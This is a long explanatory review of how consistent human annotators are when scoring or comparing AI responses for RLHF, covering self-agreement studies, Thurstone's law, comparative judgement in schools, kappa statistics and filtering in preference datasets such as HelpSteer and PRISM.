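Experience doesn't always make preferences consistent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas. The patrons also reversed their preferences, including on bets that lose money on average. They had plenty of practice at gambling, but probably little at putting a selling price on a bet. Card traders make the same kind of deal repeatedly and lose money when they misjudge one. Annotators also get practice, but they lose nothing when they make a choice they would later regret, and they seldom find out about it.

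A preference can also be worth learning even if it isn't fixed. If an annotator picks A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula represents this as a score difference of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to score A somewhat higher than B, which may be right.

Whether it is right depends on why the annotator picks B the other 25% of the time. Suppose the annotator always picks A under three wordings of the question and always picks B under a fourth. The 75% then depends on the developer's mix of wordings as much as on the annotator, and it would fall to zero if the developer used only the fourth wording. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish preferences that shift between legitimate considerations from answers that follow surface wording or the order of presentation.

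### How often people repeat their own answers

Researchers can partly check whether a preference is settled by asking people the same question again, but they seldom do. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in language research and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Few had measured this self-agreement, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

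Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 16 paid annotators labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks and repeated the work two weeks later.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neutral? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
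| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People disagreed with their own earlier label about 26% of the time and with someone else's about 33% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators would therefore show up even if one person labelled everything twice. But the researchers deliberately chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both rates would probably be lower on ordinary texts. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the study finished it.

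Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement to diagnose why people disagree. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, they probably have different opinions. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult. The experiment didn't support this. Two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates. The experts also hardly agreed with each other on the labels.

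Moral choices may be steadier. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with large differences between people. They changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it. Each question described the patients by a few features, so someone who settled on a rule, such as favouring the younger patient, could apply it every time. The lower rate therefore doesn't prove that people hold firmer views about kidneys than about offensive language.

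A changed answer isn't always an error. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues observed that an annotator's understanding of a concept changes while working through the data. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, but the two agreed with each other far more than before, with a correlation of 0.68. They may have learned to apply the scale in the same way. Part of the improvement could also be statistical, because the set included texts on which their original scores were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement.

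Some parts of a judgement may be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function, doing this three times over several months. The expert put the divisions in similar places each time but often changed the labels, despite having invented the labelling scheme. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one person.

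### Inconsistent ratings of AI responses and prompts

Most datasets used for RLHF never show a person the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that allow at least a partial check. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's scores, from 0 to 100, for the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, each with its own remedy. The last column of the table shows how they classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave the same response two very different scores.

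| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested remedy | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Use it for training | 1 (2%) |

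They propose four tests to tell these types apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the presentation order, or check whether a person's answers to related items are consistent. Different answers to an identical item suggest a non-attitude, and different answers to a reworded one suggest a constructed preference.

To find inconsistent scores in PRISM, the researchers used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They found 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of these 136 pairs. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one response better. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of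 19.9%. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs instead of 683, so the higher figure probably describes a much looser set of comparisons.

The 44 classified cases are those in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A chatbot response that only repeated the user's question received scores of 47 and 1, which the researchers attributed to inattention.

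These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because all 44 cases were already at least 15 points apart. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what a person could care about. They labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they assumed from the start that nobody has preferences about greetings. An annotator could instead have misread the scale once, or liked "Hi there!" at first and tired of it later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

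PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. For these, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed plainly worse, but annotators scored it at least 15 points lower than the milder one 7.9% of the time.

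A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. One of the reactor prompts mentions rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group found the first more harmful, and some may have had a reason. Hardly anyone found the equivalent pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives harmful, and only 5% of annotators gave its two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. Li and colleagues also made most of their dataset borderline, with 64% of the prompts in the middle three of 11 harm levels, where judgements are least likely to be firm.

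The study claims that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This part of the study defines inconsistency differently. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's scores. They split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. To imitate the small panels that developers use, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

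An annotator's scores can vary within a theme without contradicting each other. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. On this measure, someone who gives 90 to everything involving children counts as consistent, while someone who gives a low score to a question about protecting children and a high score to a request for help in harming them counts as inconsistent, though the second is arguably the better judge. The removed half may therefore have included annotators who distinguished carefully between prompts on the same theme.

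The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. The paper's appendix reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts, which would be 11.3% of 150, when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. Adding the two gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the origin of the headline figure. Either way, the result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict on borderline prompts, but not that the discarded verdicts were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

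Both datasets consist of scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on choices between two responses. An annotator could score two responses 80 and 60 one week and 60 and 40 the next, lowering both scores by 20 points but still preferring the first response. The inconsistency rates therefore don't measure the share of pairwise labels that would flip.

The best way to reduce this uncertainty is to repeat some comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. This is enough to judge a dataset but not an individual annotator. Someone who picks the same response 75% of the time will match their own earlier answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), or on 12 or 13 of 20 repeated pairs. Someone clicking at random will match on about 10, and chance typically moves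 either count by about two. Over 500 pooled repeats, the same difference in match rates would be far larger than chance variation.

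## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Evidence is mixed on whether people compare more consistently than they score, though many researchers believe they do. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief on AI responses and found no support for it. Experts judging paintings, however, have agreed somewhat more when comparing than when scoring. The highest reliability figures for comparisons come from schools, where researchers combine many judgements of each essay.

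### How disagreement becomes distance

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days will sometimes change their mind about which is better. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency to measure quality. He supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. If the samples differ greatly, these fluctuations hardly matter and the better one nearly always wins. If they are close, it wins only a little more than half the time. The share of wins therefore shows how far apart the samples are:

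S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the usual impressions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations that measure how much those impressions fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The value x is the number of standard deviations on a bell curve that corresponds to the share of people or occasions favouring the first sample.

In the simplest case, which Thurstone called Case V, both impressions fluctuate equally and independently. Taking the size of the fluctuation as the unit of distance gives:

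S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x

The 1.4142 is the square root of 2, because the difference between two independent impressions fluctuates more than either impression does. Suppose 76% of choices favour A over B. On a bell curve, 76% of the area lies below a point 0.71 standard deviations above the middle, so x is 0.71 and the distance is 1.0. A share of 92% gives a distance of 2.0, and an even split gives 0. A unanimous choice gives no finite distance, so the method works only with pairs close enough that people sometimes disagree. The Bradley–Terry formula uses a similar curve and gives much the same results.

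Thurstone derived his law for one person judging the same pair many times. He thought it would also work for a group judging each pair once, unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". AI responses can easily split annotators this way. If 76% of them like jokes and 24% can't stand them, the law might put a joking response one unit ahead of a serious one, which describes neither group.

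### What a comparison cancels and what it discards

A person in a generous mood may think better of both samples, and this shared error cancels out when the two are compared. In Thurstone's formula, it makes r, the correlation between the two impressions, positive. If r is 0.5 instead of 0, the difference between the impressions fluctuates by 1 unit instead of 1.41, and someone comparing two items one unit apart picks the better one 84% of the time instead of 76%. Thurstone doubted that the benefit was large for complex things like handwriting. He also noted an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look worse.

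Comparisons also remove differences in how people use a scale, because nobody has to decide what a "4" means to say which of two paintings is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on composition and four other aspects. The experts could look at reference paintings that showed what each score meant, but a painting's score still depended partly on who scored it. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

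Comparisons produce better estimates than scores when they are accurate enough to make up for the information they lose. A comparison doesn't record how good each item is or by how much one wins. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) describes the argument for scores, which is that a set of scores also gives a ranking, but two scores can't be recovered from one choice. This argument would be decisive if people scored and chose with equal care and skill, but in the paper's experiments on a variety of tasks, individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons.

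A developer can recover some of that information by collecting a few scores as well. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings mainly by the experts' comparisons, then used a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to place the ranking on the five-point scale. Scores from two statistical methods differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without those paintings' scores.

### Judging together and judging apart

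A comparison can also change what people value. In 1998, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee reported an experiment with two servings of ice cream. One was 7 ounces in a small, overfilled cup, and the other was 8 ounces in a large, underfilled cup. Among people who saw only one serving, those shown the 7 ounces offered to pay more, but people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces. It is hard to judge 8 ounces on its own but easy to see that a cup is underfilled, and seeing both servings makes the amounts easy to compare.

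Judging options side by side is clearly better for someone who wants more ice cream, but it isn't always better. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people comparing options exaggerate small differences that they would hardly notice when using just one. A shopper may pay extra for the slightly sharper of two televisions and never notice the difference at home. Chatbot users, like the shopper at home, usually see one response at a time. An annotator comparing two responses may reward an extra paragraph that no user would have missed.

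A second response can expose an error in the first. An annotator who saw only "Jacob Zuma" as the answer to a question about South Africa's president might accept it. If "Cyril Ramaphosa" appears beside it, the annotator can tell that at least one answer is wrong and has a reason to check. This is a strong argument for judging responses together when the question is factual. For tone or length, the better format depends on whether the developer cares more about small differences or about how a response strikes someone reading it alone.

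### Scores and choices for the same AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether scores and comparisons agree, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and counted the response with the higher score as the winner. Scores and choices disagreed 58% of the time according to the paper, though its detailed results add up to about 59%.

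In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so fewer than half of the preferences flipped. The table shows the breakdown, along with the results of Dsouza and Kovatchev, who had the same people use both formats.

| Scores compared with choices | 2023 test, different people | 2025 test, same people |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 60% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45% | 28% |
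| Opposite winners | 14% | 12% |

When two responses both get a 6, a developer who collects scores learns nothing about how they rank. But a tie in the scores is compatible with a narrow win in a comparison, while opposite winners would train a reward model toward opposite preferences. In the 2023 test, both formats produced a winner in about 42% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those.

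Even so, the verdicts from the two formats matched on only 41% of pairs. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched on about 33%, given how often each format produced ties and winners. The change of format doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two groups of workers using the same format would also have disagreed often. When four workers compared the same pair, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

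Dsouza and Kovatchev removed this problem by having each of their 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate course, work in both formats at different times. Two annotators judged each of 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They scored each response from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better response or said that neither was better. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

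Neither format was clearly more reliable. Two annotators gave the same verdict 59% of the time when choosing and 54% of the time when the researchers worked out the winner from the annotators' scores. If a tie counts as compatible with any verdict, agreement was 81% for choices and 86% for scores. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores.

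An annotator's scores and choices gave the same verdict 60% of the time, barely more often than two annotators' choices agreed. The difference was larger on the other measures, where an annotator's scores and choices had a kappa of 0.50 and gave compatible verdicts 88% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scores and choices may measure related but different things. The study can't establish this, because no annotator answered the same question twice in the same format. People change many of their labels even when the question stays the same, so some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency.

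They also found that the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. They conclude that the difficulty lies more in the task than in the responses. But with only two annotators per pair, chance largely determines which pairs show strong disagreement, so the overlap would be low even if some responses were harder to judge.

The format can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, then had people judge the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people scored the responses instead, the score-trained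 model's picks improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 percentage points and the choice-trained model's by 4.3, a difference that could easily be chance with 553 prompts. The choice-trained model's clear lead had disappeared, so developers using only one kind of test would have reached different conclusions depending on which they used.

### Newer tests and the cost of comparing

Painting experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Two days after the experts had scored 50 paintings, Zhao and colleagues had each of them compare 612 pairs of the same paintings. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs, against 28.7% when the researchers derived verdicts from their scores. Kappa was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for scores. When the researchers repeated some pairs, individual experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time, though the repeats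 came soon enough that the experts may have remembered some answers.

Part of the advantage may come from the five-point scale. With only five scores for 50 paintings, a person must give both paintings the same score in at least 18% of possible pairs, even when they can see a difference. The experts also always scored the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons.

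The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the scores about 7. Judging a pair didn't take much longer than scoring a painting, but there were 12 times as many pairs as paintings. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of scoring, because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to pay several people to score items than one person to compare them.

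Other tasks need fewer comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. They worked faster and agreed more when comparing than when scoring. Ties can't explain the difference, because the researchers left out pairs with equal scores. In translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that people agreed more when they judged two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. It estimates that simply ranking the two costs about a third less than marking errors. But marking errors is much more work than giving a score, so this is weak evidence about scores.

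### What schools have learned about pooling comparisons

Education researchers have for years used a method called comparative judgement to grade work that is hard to mark with a checklist, such as essays. Teachers or examiners pick the better essay in each of many pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns their choices into a scale.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of such comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. They recommend collecting at least ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each item then appears in about 20 comparisons, since every comparison involves two items. For 50 essays, that is 500 comparisons out of 1,225 possible pairs. San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) had earlier analysed 49 school assessments and found that 10 to 14 appearances per item gave a reliability of 0.70 and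 26 to 37 gave 0.90. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 appearances per item, based on simulations in which the researchers knew the true quality of every item. That number is for estimating the reliability accurately, which takes more comparisons than reaching an acceptable level.

Kinnear and colleagues found that the number of judges made no significant difference once they accounted for the numbers of comparisons and items. This doesn't make it safe to use very few judges. In one dataset with nine novice judges, a common measure of reliability was 0.76, but random halves of the group produced scales that correlated at only 0.26.

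The common measure is scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in the estimated scores that isn't estimation error:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the SSR is 3.2/4, or 0.80. The errors come from the fitted formula, so nobody has to repeat a comparison. Split-halves reliability is a more direct test. Researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's comparisons, and correlate the two scales. They repeat this many times and report the typical correlation.

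Across the 101 datasets, median reliability was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Much of this gap arises because each half contains only half the data. A standard correction, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the halves, raises 0.79 to 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues consider scale separation an adequate substitute for split halves if researchers require a value of at least 0.80 instead of the usual 0.70. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) also found that the two measures agreed well across 26 assessments, but treated differences of up to 0.3 as small.

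Scale separation can overstate reliability because its formula assumes that each essay has one quality for all judges. If some judges reward style and others reward argument, the estimated error can be too small. Adaptive software can cause a larger problem because it uses earlier results to choose informative pairs, often matching essays that seem similar in quality. Even if the judges choose at random, some essays will win their first few comparisons, and the software will then mostly pair them with other early winners. They will rarely meet the early losers again, so later comparisons won't correct for the luck, and the scores will spread out as if the essays really differed. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which random data produced reliability values above 0.8.

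This casts doubt on some of the best-known results. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays that 23 teachers and examiners compared using adaptive pairing. The ranking may well have been good, but the 0.97 isn't strong evidence that it was. Comparing split halves also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a liking for long essays, because both halves will have it.

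Collecting more comparisons also doesn't remove differences in taste. Kinnear and colleagues found three datasets with scale separation below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, ordinary people were comparing food or drink (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza). Choosing the better of two AI responses can also be a matter of taste, though it is sometimes closer to grading an essay.

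### A reliable scale from unreliable judgements

A scale can be reliable even when the individual judgements behind it are not. Suppose a judge picks the better of two essays only 65% of the time. The majority of 25 such judges will be right about 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Likewise, the five painting experts were unanimous on fewer than half of the pairs, but the ranking with one expert dropped still correlated 0.975 with the full panel's.

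The school results come from 20 or more comparisons per essay, so they don't show that a single label in an RLHF dataset is reliable. Averaging over similar pairs can make a reward model's scores more reliable without making the individual labels more reliable.

### Picking the best and the worst

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between comparing two items and ranking a long list. People see a small set, usually four items, and pick the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which used the method to measure emotion in tweets, points out that these two answers settle five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Researchers can score an item by taking the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. Twice as many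 sets as items is usually enough. That means 200 sets for 100 tweets, with each tweet appearing in eight.

The method needs some disagreement, as Thurstone's does. When people disagree about which of two words is angrier, their split votes give the words similar scores. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) calls this the desired outcome, and tests the method by splitting the answers in half and comparing the scales the two halves produce, instead of counting how often people agree.

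Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ordinary scores for judging how positive or negative words and phrases are. They collected more than 64,000 answers in each format. When the answers were split in half, the results from the two halves correlated 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for scores. The advantage was greater for phrases, which are harder to judge than single words. This advantage may not carry over to chatbot responses, because an annotator comparing four 300-word responses has to read 1,200 words and keep all four responses in mind before picking two.

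## How far do people agree about AI responses, and what does disagreement mean?

AI developers can rarely afford twenty comparisons of every response, so some collect a single label per pair and others collect three to five. How useful one label is depends partly on whether another person would have given the same one. In most preference datasets, two people pick the same response 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. When they differ, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from a chatbot.

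### Early agreement rates

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose among four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with hired annotators 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI switched to comparing pairs of summaries and took more care over its annotators. It trained them on a shared set of comparisons, kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the poorest performers. On one set of summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures exclude pairs where either person had no preference. Across the training data, two annotators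 agreed 72% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the InstructGPT project, which covered a much wider range of tasks. About 40 contractors passed a screening test, received detailed instructions and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

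Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. This figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had vetted them on how well they wrote, not on their choices.

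### What 63% means after allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa, the measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, comes from a short formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options that people choose equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, so an observed rate of 63% gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.26. The 60% agreement among OpenAI's researchers in 2019 gives a higher kappa, about 0.47, because chance agreement among four options is only 0.25. By a common convention, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

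An agreement rate can also give a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and every annotator picks it with probability a. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

Each annotator would be right about 75% of the time if all annotators were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, but both assumptions are doubtful.

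Anthropic's researchers designed the task, so they may well have judged more accurately than the crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would need to be right only 66% of the time to produce the same 63% agreement.

Mistakes are probably not independent either, because some pairs are harder than others. If everyone gets the same 26% of pairs right and guesses on the rest, two people agree on the 26% and on half of the others, which again makes 63%. But each person is right only 63% of the time. People can also make the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, and two people who are both fooled by a fake link agree even though both are wrong.

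Kappa can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, annotators marked whether each response leaked something and whether it omitted something. They agreed about equally often on the two questions, 78.4% and 75.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of responses, so two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time.

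The lower kappa reflects a real problem, although *PrivacyAlign* describes it as deflated. These figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second would have marked it only about a quarter of the time. The annotators agreed mostly on responses that had nothing wrong with them. *PairPref* (2026) has a more extreme case, in which two people checking invented requests gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time but had a kappa of −0.010. Readers need both the agreement rate and kappa, along with how often people gave each answer.

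### Agreement in newer data

According to Lambert, the largest recent releases of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each given to three to five annotators. Over 6,400 people took part, including software engineers for the coding prompts. Annotators chose a winner on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, though they could say that neither response was valid.

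Other projects had specialists compare longer work. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked documents and other products from their own occupations, spending an average of more than an hour on each comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports. Three people with at least a master's degree judged each pair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive.

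| Source | What people compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot responses | — | 0.890, weighted and after filtering |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | — |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 71.4% | 0.428 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Responses involving private information | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 0.118 (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure) |

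Experts who spent an hour on a comparison agreed with each other about as often as OpenAI's contractors had in 2022. People agree less when they have to decide which of two decent pieces of work is better overall than when they check facts. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked AI-produced work against factual criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct, and any two gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. General carelessness therefore doesn't explain the lower agreement on overall comparisons.

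Agreement drops further on matters of taste. The experts Lv and colleagues recruited had a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

How researchers count ties can alone change an agreement rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 60 pairs and opposite winners in 15, and in the other 25 one of them calls a tie. Agreement is 60% if the researchers count a tie against a winner as disagreement, 72.5% if they give it half credit, and 80% if they drop those pairs, as OpenAI did in its summarisation work.

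The choice of pairs matters about as much. In that project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question to remove easy pairs, so their 71.4% could reflect better judgement than a higher rate on a mix of easy and hard pairs. Training also raises agreement, at least with the trainers, since OpenAI kept the annotators who agreed with its own researchers.

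Filtering has the largest effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of the 2025 dataset, report kappa at each step:

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three most similar answers per pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average answer rounded to a tie | 0.878 |

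If five annotators answer 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response, the first three answers are kept and the other two are discarded. This filtering would make even random data look reliable. When five people toss coins, at least three always get the same side, so the three most similar results agree perfectly. HelpSteer's six-point scale and smaller panels make the effect less extreme, but the figure of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from data filtered in the same way. It measures how consistent the remaining labels are, and can't be used to predict how often two new annotators would agree.

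The weighting also helps, because this version of kappa penalises large differences on the scale much more than small ones. It therefore penalises two people who each call a different response "slightly better" no more than two who favour the same response, one slightly and the other strongly. But only the first disagreement affects a reward model that learns just from which response won.

Filtering can still improve the data if it removes careless work. For the scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The dataset excludes about half of all annotations. But OpenAI's attempts to filter its data on summaries generally made the reward model less accurate.

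A model can match the majority verdict more often than two people agree with each other, because a majority verdict is easier to predict than one person's choice. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, but an AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as an upper limit for models. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound on any model trained on their labels, but they test models against the majority verdict of three experts.

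### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the disagreements that filtering usually removes. They obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverged, and in MultiPref, 39% did.

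The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table shows the main categories. Disagreement about a single pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
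| Taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

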